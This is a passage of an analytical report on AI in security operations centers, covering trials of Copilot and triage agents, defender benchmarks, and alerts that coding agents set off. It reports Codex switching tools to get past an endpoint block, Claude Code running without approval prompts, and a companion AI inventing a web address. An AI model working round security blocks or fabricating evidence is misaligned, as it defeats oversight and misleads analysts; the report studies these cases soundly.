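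It is also unclear whether the Aware analysts were wrong to trust the agent. The control group caught more of the planted misses partly because they suspected more emails in general, wrongly calling 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for the Aware group. Bono's scoring gave four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. On the 20 cleared emails, an analyst who accepted every verdict would have scored 19 points. The Aware group averaged about 18.5 and the controls about 15.7.

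The ranking changes if catching a malicious email is worth more than about five points. Reviewing the emails with the agent's verdicts then beats accepting all the verdicts, and above about 14 points, reviewing the emails without the verdicts is best. These thresholds don't count the analysts' time. The choice between the two readings therefore depends mostly on how much harm a missed malicious email does, which the trial did not measure.

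The design could have made automation bias look larger or smaller than it is. Aware analysts saw the planted miss only after the fifth email, while controls could see it at any point, so tiredness may explain part of the gap. Bono compares misses only for the Aware and control groups, and the Blind group's results would help show whether it does. The planted misses were also emails that the real agent had judged correctly. Its real mistakes are probably on harder emails, which unaided analysts would also miss more often. But the analysts were using the agent for the first time, and someone who has seen it be right for six months may check even less.

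A SOC could automatically close the emails the agent clears but send a random few to analysts without showing them the agent's verdict. This would take little analyst time and would let the SOC estimate how many attacks the agent is mistakenly clearing.

Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts, which Bono attributes to junior staff triaging reported phishing every day. The agent takes over this work, so the trial gives some support to the concern that automation removes the practice that makes people good at checking.

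The seller ran this trial, and its marketing has been less careful than its research. Microsoft's product announcement (2026) cites "independent randomized controlled studies" and verdicts that were 77% more accurate. That figure matches Bono's result for a perfect agent, but the gain was 48% with the 80% agent. Both figures are gains in F1, a score that combines the share of flagged emails that are malicious with the share of malicious emails caught. However, Bono planted errors, published the 46% figure and set out the formulas, so outsiders can check the conclusions, as the calculations above do.

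### The Security Copilot trials of 2023 and 2024

Microsoft's earlier trials tested Security Copilot, an assistant that analysts consult while they work. It summarizes incidents, explains attackers' scripts and suggests responses. For *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) recruited 149 novices with basic IT skills and 147 professionals who serve large companies through a staffing agency. Everyone worked on two staged attacks, a ransomware intrusion and a fraud that used a hijacked mailbox. A random half of each group had Copilot.

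| Effect of Copilot | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score on multiple-choice questions | 35% higher | 7% higher |
| Time for all tasks, at equal accuracy | 26% less | 23% less |
| Time to summarize an incident | 29% less | 46% less |
| Time to choose a response | 19% less (may be chance) | 26% more |

The overall savings are close to the 25% that Casoria and colleagues assume for a correct AI answer. Professionals were slower with Copilot only when choosing a response. Edelman and colleagues suggest this was because the task was by far the shortest and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Professionals also scored the same on this task with or without Copilot, so they probably already knew the answers. Faster software would reduce the delay, but experts will still lose time whenever they consult a tool about something they already know.

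The summaries are weaker evidence. An AI grader counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, and professionals with Copilot included about seven, compared with fewer than five without it. Those with Copilot could paste in its summary, and the grader had no instructions to look for false statements, so a summary with invented details could score as well as an accurate one.

Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes, but novices without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many gave up. Copilot users may have been imagining how long work of the same quality would take by hand, but Edelman and colleagues conclude that they overestimated the saving about sevenfold. This is a good reason to be skeptical when security teams report in surveys that AI has made them much more productive.

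Microsoft later ran similar trials outside the SOC. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) used 162 identity administrators to test an agent that manages log-in policies.

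### Evidence from outside Microsoft

The newest large trial of SOC analysts outside Microsoft also involved the seller of the tool being tested. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to work with or without an AI investigator made by Dropzone AI. Dropzone supported the study and is a corporate member of the association, but the association's researchers analyzed the data. Everyone investigated two alerts that had already been escalated, one about access to a cloud storage folder and one about failed log-ins. The control group used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

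People with the AI finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. If those speedups held for all escalated alerts, analysts could handle about 1.8 to 2.6 times as many in the same hours. Quality also fell less with the AI. From the first alert to the second, the share of key investigative steps completed fell by 29% for people without the AI and by 16% for those with it, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

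The association reports that people with AI were 22% and 29% more accurate, but Virtualization Review gives accuracy scores of 97% with AI against 86% without, and 85% against 81%, which are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The two sources must be using different measures, so the speed results are a safer guide.

The trial also provides little evidence about automation bias. Virtualization Review takes the two groups' similar reported confidence as a sign that people did not rely too much on the AI, but similar confidence could equally mean that people trusted wrong answers as much as right ones. Testing for over-reliance requires cases in which the AI is wrong, as in Bono's trial. A case in which the AI wrongly cleared an attack would have shown whether people noticed.

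University researchers have mostly used other methods. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes building an AI companion inside a university SOC where 10 to 20 student analysts did most of the triage. The researchers watched analysts use it on live tickets. Such observation is more realistic than an experiment but cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a few had evidence from live operations. They rank the Security Copilot trial among vendor studies and preprints, below peer-reviewed field studies with analysts. A randomized trial by researchers independent of vendors would be more useful than another product trial, especially if it ran for months.

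### AI defenders working alone

Tests of AI without an analyst vary in how much of the work the AI does. Exams are the easiest to score. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about records of malicious programs running in a test environment and 588 about reports on attackers. A model got credit only if it chose every correct option and no wrong one. Models correctly answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions and 43% to 53% of the questions about reports, while guessing would have scored less than 2% on either set.

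Those scores are mostly out of date, because the study predates GPT-5 and Claude 4. Its format also has a lasting limit, because the model receives the relevant records with the question. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) instead required models to search 57 tables of Microsoft security logs to answer questions about an attack, and the best model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognized nearly all false alarms and most real attacks in two sets of alerts, one of 100 and one of 35. The smaller set held only five real attacks. The models also received the network recording behind each alert, so they did not have to find the evidence.

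Many agents fail at searching, as did the five standard designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by dividing the work among specialized agents. One agent decides what kind of behavior an alert concerns, others query the relevant systems, and another combines the evidence into a decision. The researchers, from George Mason University and the vendor Fluency Security, used investigations from real SOCs.

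| System | F1 for alerts that need action | False-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 seconds |
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 seconds |

The improvement took 5.7 times as many tokens as a single agent with tools, but those tokens still cost little compared with an analyst's time. The published results do not include how many real attacks CORTEX missed, which is a more serious gap because a SOC needs that number most before letting it close alerts. The correct answers also came from the original analysts' decisions, so an agent that noticed something they had missed would lose points.

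Tsegai and colleagues do report misses, and their improved design caught 96.9% of attack-related alerts. However, 220 of the 225 alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which an attacker probes a website for hidden folders or weak plug-ins. The system missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. Five is too few to calculate a rate, but the 96.9% mostly measures how well the system recognizes noisy scans, and a SOC is more concerned with intruders who have finished scanning and got in.

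Their results also depended more on the choice of model than on its size. With the same design, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 of 0.952 on a 300-alert subset, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. Removing the agent that challenges each decision cut token use by more than half and barely changed F1. A SOC could therefore run a good triage agent on its own hardware, but it would have to test the exact combination of model and design it plans to use.

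An AI defender that catches nearly all attacks can still send analysts many false alarms. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test on security incidents, caught 97.1% of real attacks, almost the same share as the improved design of Tsegai and colleagues. But it rejected only 73.4% of false alarms, while theirs rejected about 99%. At those rates, if a SOC received 1,000 alerts, ten of them real, the SIR-Bench agent would pass about 273 to analysts and the other system about 21, with nearly all ten attacks included in each case.

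Much of that difference probably comes from the tests. About 42% of the harmless alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues were ordinary log-ins to a mail server, which are easy to dismiss. *SIR-Bench* also compares its agent with experienced analysts, who typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those are rough ranges from SOC operations, and the analysts did not work on the same cases. A SOC can only learn how accurate an agent is on its own alerts by running the agent on them and checking a sample of the answers.

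### Attack and defense at the same price

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared what a dollar of AI buys in attack and in defense. The attack tasks were the 39 puzzles in Cybench, which come from hacking competitions and require the AI to break into or decode something to find a hidden text. The defense tasks came from Splunk's Boss of the SOC, a 2017 competition in which players search a fictional company's logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The AI had to answer 31 questions and got hints after wrong answers. Each model tried every task three times and could spend up to $2.10 on each try.

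The table divides each model's total cost by its number of successful tries. The published costs per solved puzzle are about three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three tries by the average number of successes per try.

| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Cost per solved try | Defense questions answered | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | $0.39 | 90% | $0.67 |
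| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86% | $0.48 | 83% | $0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | $0.44 | 94% | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | $1.06 | 97% | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% | $0.48 | 96% | $0.38 |

Three of the five models cost less per success on defense than on attack, and the other two cost less on attack, so defense did not consistently lag. The best model for defense was among the weaker ones for attack, so a SOC that chooses its AI based on hacking scores may choose the wrong one.

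Extra spending had a different effect on the two sides. Kassianik and colleagues replayed the same runs with a limit of $0.80 and compared the results with the full budget:

| Model | Attack, share solved | Defense, share of competition points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |

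For two of the three models, a larger budget improved attack much more than defense. GPT-5.5 was the exception because it had already solved most of the puzzles cheaply. In a separate run, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its defense score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers' explanation is that an attacking agent uses extra money to recover from false starts, while a defending agent often spends it on more searches after missing the key evidence. The triage test showed a similar pattern, as the most expensive of its five standard designs performed worst.

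This matters for defender labor because an attacker with cheap AI can keep trying, while a SOC whose AI defender misses attacks needs more than a bigger budget. It needs better searches, better records or a person who knows where to look. But the experiment is weak evidence of who would win, because solving a puzzle and answering a question about an old attack are different jobs. Also, 23 of the 31 defense questions came with the answers to earlier questions, which a real analyst would have to work out. The costs also leave out the log system and the time analysts would spend reviewing the answers.

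Another reason the defense scores are probably too high is that the competition has been public since 2017, and some models seem to have learned the answers in training. Given only the questions and no logs, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra earned 13.1% and 18.4%, so their scores with the logs are better evidence of investigative skill. Cybench is also public, which raises the same doubt about the attack scores.

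Safety rules distorted the comparison in the other direction. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 tries at the attack puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. On defense, Fable refused in only five of 93 tries and earned 88.4% of the points. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's attack score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Defense scores fell for Sol (from 91.4% to 78.8%), Luna and Terra, for reasons the study could not establish. Refusals may slow attackers who depend on these models, but DeepSeek v4 Flash, which anyone can use, refused nothing and solved 86% of the attack puzzles.

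### Tests with both sides on the same network

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of hacking contests in which each team attacks the other's machines while protecting its own. Unlike separate tests of attack and defense, these contests can show what happens when a defender interferes with an attack in progress. Attackers often ran out of time to complete multi-step attacks in the 15-minute rounds. Defenders often found and blocked the weak point faster, but sometimes broke the service they were protecting. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if the service kept running, they found no significant difference between the two sides.

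That result is evidence against the idea that AI must favor attackers, but it does not prove the sides are equal, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. The short rounds also favor defenders, because a real intruder may have days. The agents could patch a machine immediately, while a company may have to test the patch, wait for a period of low use and get someone's approval. The researchers recommend adding such delays to future tests.

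*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses larger simulated networks and measures how much the defender spends as well as what the attacker captures. One setup puts a single defender agent on a machine that traffic has to pass through. Another puts an independent agent on every machine, so a network with six machines needs six agents and one with 30 needs 30. An attacker needs only one way in, but a company using the second setup would see its AI costs grow with every machine it adds.

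## Alerts that deployed agents cause and alerts they clear in live networks

Experiments cannot show how much work AI agents add to or remove from a real SOC, because the researchers choose the alerts. Security vendors have begun to publish records of the alerts that agents set off on customers' machines, and a few researchers have followed analysts using AI on live cases. But the vendors profit from the problem they describe, and the studies of analysts are small or hard to interpret.

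### Why a coding agent looks like an intruder

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex write software and run commands on a developer's computer. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the EDR vendor Sophos, lists the rules these agents set off on customers' Windows machines during seven days in June 2026. Some rules block an action, and others silently record it. Sophos grouped both kinds by the attacker's goal each rule is meant to catch and counted the machines affected.

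| Attacker's goal | Share of blocking rules set off | Share of silent rules set off |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (stealing passwords and log-in data) | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution (running suspicious commands or programs) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evading defenses | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (taking orders from an outside machine) | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Much of this activity had ordinary explanations. An agent that operates a web browser for a developer needs the developer's log-ins, so one popular add-on decrypts sensitive data the browser has stored, as password-stealing malware does. One rule that detects this behavior accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. Another rule, more than five years old, detects an odd way of formatting commands that attackers once used to disguise them, and agents now happen to format commands similarly.

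Agents also cause trouble by persisting after a block. In one case, Codex tried to download the standard Python installer. Sophos' software blocked the built-in Windows tool Codex used, because attackers often download malware that way. Within about ten minutes, Codex tried several variations and then a different built-in tool, which the software also blocked. Security teams used to treat that kind of switching as a sign of a human attacker, because a simple malicious script stops when its one method fails.

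Intruders and agents both pursue a goal on somebody else's computer, using that person's account and the tools already there. Detection rules match actions, and the reason for an action usually isn't recorded. A few cases were unclear even to Sophos. In one, Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at log-in, and the analysts could not confirm why without the script's contents.

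Sophos calls the shift "not large yet" and its data a short first pass. It also calls the trend clear, but one week of data cannot establish a trend. The figures are shares of the rules that agents set off, so they would be the same whether the average agent set off one rule a day or one a year.

Sophos does not give the number of machines either, but its percentages are consistent with fewer than a hundred. The shares for blocking rules match counts of 41 and 21 out of 73, the smallest total that fits all the published figures. The shares within credential access match a total of 47. Larger totals would also fit.

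These hits also don't measure analyst work. Blocking rules stop the action without waiting for a person, and silent rules may never add anything to an analyst's queue. The work comes when someone has to find out whether a blocked action was an attack, or respond to a developer who complains that a tool has stopped working.

### A case that stayed open

Elastic, another security vendor, published a July 2026 case that shows how long such an investigation can take. On a developer's Mac, commands running under Claude Code logged in to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel that made an app on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed a background program to keep the tunnel alive. An intruder would do this to keep access, but a developer might also do it to check a private dashboard from elsewhere.

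No single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic's researchers started from two warnings, traced both to the same laptop, and pieced together four days of activity. Some of the earlier alerts concerned tunnel and VPN programs that many people use legitimately. The log-in address belonged to a free tunnel service used by both attackers and developers, so its poor reputation did not show whether the activity was malicious. The researchers still considered both explanations possible.

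A SOC could have asked the laptop's owner, though Elastic's account does not describe this. A phone call may be the quickest way to resolve many of these alerts, but it takes time from two people, and the developer may not know everything the agent did. In many companies, the logs won't show it either. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) covers a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries. At 53% of organizations, logs record agent activity under a developer's identity or access token, and two in five said they could not reconstruct what an agent had done. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this problem. Still, the logging result describes a specific practice, so it is probably more reliable than the survey's finding that 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI.

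When an agent shares a developer's account, the analyst has to separate the person's actions from the agent's before judging either. The same alert on an ordinary employee's laptop does not need that step. An alert caused by an agent may therefore take longer than average to investigate, even though it is more likely to be harmless.

### Tuning rules down or investigating everything

Suppose a rule fires ten times a month and nine of those alerts are real attacks, so analysts learn to take it seriously. If coding agents then set it off another 90 times a month, all harmlessly, only 9% of its alerts are real attacks. At 30 minutes each, the extra alerts take 45 hours a month, more than one analyst's working week.

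A SOC can avoid that burden by exempting known agents from the rule, but an intruder who takes control of an agent, or launches commands through it, is then exempt too. Elastic advises against closing alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor appears in the chain of programs. It recommends treating the routine commands that agents launch as background information and keeping alerts for serious outcomes, such as exposed credentials, tunnels and programs that restart themselves.

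Sophos takes a similar view. It has already adjusted the old rule about formatting, since the format alone is weak evidence of an attack. It would keep other rules as they are, because decrypting browser credentials is risky whoever does it. This is sensible, but it leaves the SOC with the most time-consuming alerts, since the ones that were easy to tune away were probably also the quickest to close.

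Narrow exceptions to a detection rule sacrifice less coverage than broad ones. A SOC could allow one approved add-on to read browser data on the laptops of developers who use it, and keep the rule for everyone else. The SOC would need to know which agents run on which machines, and that information is only starting to become available. Microsoft (2026) announced that its device-management and security software would discover agents running locally on Windows, beginning with OpenClaw and later covering Claude Code and others.

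Companies can also prevent alerts by limiting what agents do. In one of Sophos' credential cases and in Elastic's tunnel case, Claude Code was running with a setting that lets it skip asking for a person's approval. Turning that setting off would leave the decision to someone who knows what the agent is supposed to be doing, and would move some of the work from the SOC to the developers. It would not stop every risky command, since a busy developer may approve whatever appears.

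### How many agents an organization has

The number of alerts also depends on the number of agents, and published agent counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that switched on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August 2026. The company had approved 300 agents, but the software found 18,000 active on its laptops and other endpoints.

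CrowdStrike presented this case while launching a product that finds and controls agents, so it probably chose a striking example. The company would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI," meaning tools that employees use without the IT department's knowledge. Many may be ordinary coding assistants that nobody had formally listed.

Other counts from software come from companies with a similar interest. The security vendor BeyondTrust found that the number of agents in enterprise environments had risen 466.7% in a year, with more than 1,000 at some organizations (Lagonsin, 2026, *BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents*). Microsoft has hundreds of thousands in its own operations, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Microsoft sells Agent 365, the system it uses to track them. A third-party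 summary, *Microsoft Q3 FY26 earnings*, reports that tens of thousands of companies manage tens of millions of agents through that product. That averages very roughly 1,000 per company, but the average could be anywhere from about 100 to 10,000 because the figures are so imprecise.

Surveys of IT managers give much lower numbers. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports an average of 12 agents, from a survey that CIO Dive says covered 1,050 IT leaders. Jitterbit (2026) found an average of 28 in a survey of more than 1,500 decision-makers. Both companies sell software for connecting and automating business systems. TechTarget's *AI Agents and Identity Security* (2026), which BeyondTrust distributes, found an average of 22 projects, each of which may involve several agents.

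| Count | Method | Agents per organization |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, one customer | Software scan of endpoints | 18,000, of which 300 approved |
| BeyondTrust, its customers | Software records | More than 1,000 at some |
| Microsoft, Agent 365 customers | Rounded company totals | Very roughly 1,000 |
| Jitterbit | Survey | 28 |
| Salesforce | Survey | 12 |

Most of the gap between managers' and scanners' agent counts probably comes from what each counts as an agent. If 5,000 developers install the same coding assistant, an IT manager may count one agent while a scanner finds 5,000. The scanner's count is usually more useful to a SOC because each copy runs commands on a different machine under a different person's account. The manager's count is better for estimating how many kinds of behavior the SOC has to learn.

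Columbus also reports CrowdStrike's claim, which it attributed to unnamed outside research, that companies have about 90 agents per employee. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far too few for the Fortune 500. The scan covered endpoints and would have missed agents running elsewhere, but the two figures would agree only if it had missed an enormous number of them.

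Counts of agents' accounts are even harder to find. Where agents work under a developer's identity, 18,000 agents might add no new accounts, but each gives an attacker a way to use an existing account. A SOC that tracks only new accounts would miss most of the growth.

Even keeping a list of agents takes work. If Microsoft has 200,000 agents, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 people. Microsoft instead uses rules to pick out agents by their permissions, connections and use, and its system flags those with no owner. A product manager there told Redmond Channel Partner that the technology had been easier than getting IT, security, identity and business teams to meet weekly and act on the same information.

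### How many alerts each agent can cause

Under the cost model, a SOC using AI as an assistant could handle about 20% more alerts with the same analyst hours. A SOC that gets 1,000 alerts a day could therefore handle 200 more. If its organization has 2,000 agents, an assumed figure, each could cause an average of one alert every ten days before the team needs more hours.

| Agents | Alerts each agent can cause on average |
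|---|---|
| 28 | 7 a day |
| 300 | 2 every 3 days |
| 2,000 (assumed) | 1 every 10 days |
| 18,000 | 1 every 90 days |

The same company could appear in the second row or the last, depending on whether it counts only approved agents or all agents. A SOC would hardly notice 28 agents unless one malfunctioned, but 18,000 agents would use up the whole allowance if each raised one false alarm a season.

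Codex's attempt to download Python led to at least five blocks in ten minutes. With an allowance averaging one alert every ten days, that harmless task would use at least 50 days of an agent's allowance if each block became a separate alert, or ten days if the SOC's software grouped them into one. Grouping related alerts may matter as much as tuning the rules.

The example also assumes that automated tools clear agents' alerts as easily as any others. In the cost model, only 208 of the 1,000 daily alerts reach an analyst. If every agent alert needed a person, analysts would have time for about 42 more a day, so each of the 2,000 agents could cause at most one every 48 days. If those alerts also took twice as long as usual to review, the limit would be one every 96 days.

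The limit on alerts per agent falls further as the number of agents grows, because all the agents share the same 20% allowance. Suppose a SOC can just cope with 2,000 agents that each cause one alert every ten days. If the number of agents then grew at the rate BeyondTrust measured, there would be about 11,300 after a year, and the SOC could keep up only if each caused no more than one alert every 57 days.

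An organization can measure its own rate of alerts per agent by counting the alerts in which an agent launched the suspicious program and dividing by the number of agents its software can find. This rate would be more useful to a SOC than any vendor's percentages. A few badly configured agents will probably cause a large share of the alerts, and fixing those agents would be much cheaper than hiring.

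### Faster work with an AI assistant

AI also reduces defenders' work, and Microsoft has the largest set of records from live use. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), written by three Microsoft employees, compared 89 organizations that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. An incident is a group of related alerts, and resolution time runs from when an analyst first opens it to when someone marks it resolved.

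The researchers matched each adopter with an organization that had a similar estimated chance of adopting, based on its industry, country and Microsoft licenses. They then compared how resolution times changed in the two groups. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' times equally, such as a new wave of attacks.

Adopters' resolution times were about 3% longer than expected in the first month, 13% shorter in the second and 30% shorter from the third month on. Chance could easily explain the first two differences. The 30% reduction is barely statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The estimate stayed between 23% and 34% under alternative methods, though with one of them it was not statistically significant.

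A bigger problem than chance is that an organization may buy Copilot because its security budget has grown, and the same money may pay for more analysts and training. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the buyers are probably the organizations with the most to gain, so the figure would overstate the benefit for everyone else. The delay until the third month fits their explanation that teams need time to learn the tool, but it fits equally well with a newly funded team hiring people.

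The randomized trials of Copilot found time savings of 23% to 26%, which is a better estimate than the study's 30% cut in resolution time. A 30% cut in hours worked would let analysts handle about 43% more incidents in the same hours, roughly twice the extra capacity in the cost model's reference case, but resolution time includes periods when the analyst is doing something else. The study also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve and the wait before anyone opened an incident, which was the main delay in the NCSA break-in. It did not check whether analysts closed incidents correctly.

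### What analysts ask a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks, asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could use the model as they chose, through a web page. It had no connection to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules barred them from giving it confidential data.

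About 31% of the questions concerned commands, usually what a particular one does, 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Only 4% asked for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. The *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part, concludes that analysts want evidence to support their own decisions. That may be right, but the setup encouraged them to ask for evidence rather than answers, because a model that cannot see the network has little basis for deciding whether an alert is an attack.

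Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One asked about 600 questions, while 34 were in a low-use group. Daily questions rose from fewer than 10 in the first months to more than 30 by early 2024. Most questions came from people who had used the tool before.

The whole group averaged about 10 questions a day over the full period. If each answer saved five minutes, the group saved less than an hour a day on average, and about two and a half hours a day by the end. Singh and colleagues did not measure time saved or score the answers, and Ndichu and colleagues grade the work as an unreplicated preprint from a single organization. The study shows that analysts will keep using a chatbot they find helpful, but a separate chatbot that has no information about the network is unlikely to change how many analysts a SOC needs.

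### An AI companion inside a university SOC

The system in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* had access to a large university's network. Two PhD students worked there as L1 analysts, learned the routine and built an AI companion to carry it out. Given an alert, it looked up the outside address, searched the logs for the machine that had contacted it, traced that machine to a person and drafted the closing report. It used an open model small enough to run on a single computer in the SOC, so no sensitive data left the university.

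In the last four months of the project, the researchers offered the companion to other experienced analysts and studied 108 tickets (the SOC's term for cases) that six analysts ran through it between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

Analysts checked only three tickets with the AI in the first four weeks, because they still had to verify its written statements that an address had a bad reputation. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and use rose to nearly half of all tickets in the last four weeks. In Lijo's terms, the screenshots reduced the time it takes to find an error without making the AI more accurate.

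Analysts reused at least some of the companion's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. The published counts make it possible to work out where they disagreed:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept the verdict | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |
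| Total | 108 | 72 | 34 |

When analysts disagreed with the companion, they usually rated the alert less serious. They closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as benign, and 15 of those had the same cause, a type of tunnel that looks odd on a company network but is normal at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no record of it. A SOC could add this kind of knowledge to the AI's instructions, but somebody has to notice what is missing and write it down.

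In seven cases the companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers clearly blame the companion for one of these disagreements. That alert linked to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the companion reported the malware as if it had been found on the machine. Most of the others were about how much to trust an outside address with a clean reputation when the traffic matched an attack pattern.

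The companion also made up a web address in one report, and the analyst caught it only by asking where the address came from. On 12 tickets its searches found nothing, and the analyst supplied the missing facts by hand. It had no way to recognize local facts, and nothing guaranteed that it would not make things up, but it failed far less often at collecting evidence than at judging it.

### Did analysts rely on it too much?

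The researchers think analysts did not simply defer to the companion, because they changed verdicts, removed recommendations and caught mistakes. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since analysts corrected some of the companion's alarms but none of its 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but any missed attack would be among them, and nobody independently checked. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared.

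Analysts also sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On 26 tickets, they deleted its statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Sometimes they had local knowledge that resolved the uncertainty, but when they did not, later readers of the ticket would think the evidence was stronger than it was. By the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

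The estimated time saving is 30% to 50%, which would let analysts handle 1.4 to 2 times as many tickets in the same hours. The evidence for this estimate is weak because the system recorded how long tickets took with the companion, but the analysts guessed how long they took without it.

| Analyst | Median time with the companion | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
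| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new type |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they may understate the saving. But analysts chose which tickets to give the companion and may have picked those it handled well. A5 estimated a saving of ten minutes a ticket, though A5's record shows no clear saving. People can be badly wrong when they guess how long they would have taken without AI, as the novices in Microsoft's Copilot trial were. A saving of a third on suitable L1 tickets is plausible, but showing a saving of half would need a better test.

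The estimate also excludes the labor of the researchers, who spent more than a year inside the SOC before and during the companion's use. A commercial product would be available sooner but fit less well. Analysts who wrote their own instructions for the companion kept much more of its text than those who used the original default (median similarity to the final report of 98% versus 70%).

### Alerts that AI closes without a person

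How much AI can reduce the need for analysts depends largely on what share of alerts it closes without human help and how many of those closures are wrong. SOC operators have published very little on either.

*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells an AI investigator, used AI for autonomous investigations. This figure does not give the share of alerts that people never see, because an AI can investigate on its own and still pass every result to an analyst. The survey also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, which suggests that in many SOCs an AI would be closing alerts that nobody would have reviewed.

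The university companion gives a rough idea of how much cautious closure could reduce the workload. If the SOC had let it close the 38 tickets it called benign, people would still have had to handle the other 70, or 65% of the total. That 35% reduction is useful but far short of the 81.6% of alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' system closed on a test set. Even if all 38 verdicts were correct, the sample is too small to rule out a true error rate of about 8%.

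Measuring the error rate well is difficult even for a SOC that tries. If an AI defender closes 800 alerts a day and an analyst spends ten minutes rechecking each of a random 1% of them, the rechecks take 80 minutes a day and cover 2,920 alerts in a year. If none of those turned out to be part of an attack, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 300 wrongly closed alerts among the year's 292,000.

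After each confirmed intrusion, a SOC can also look up every alert the AI had closed on the affected machines and count those that belonged to the attack. This finds far more errors per hour of work than random checks, but it misses intrusions that nobody has discovered. An operator that did both would have a figure worth publishing. Vendors that run these systems for many customers could produce one most easily, but they have the least reason to publish a bad result.

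### Closing an alert and taking action

Closing alerts is different from containing an intrusion. The university companion could read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a bad run resulted only in a wasted investigation. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes Elastic's AlertZero as a technical preview that investigates alerts and proposes responses with supporting evidence. A person still has to approve those responses.

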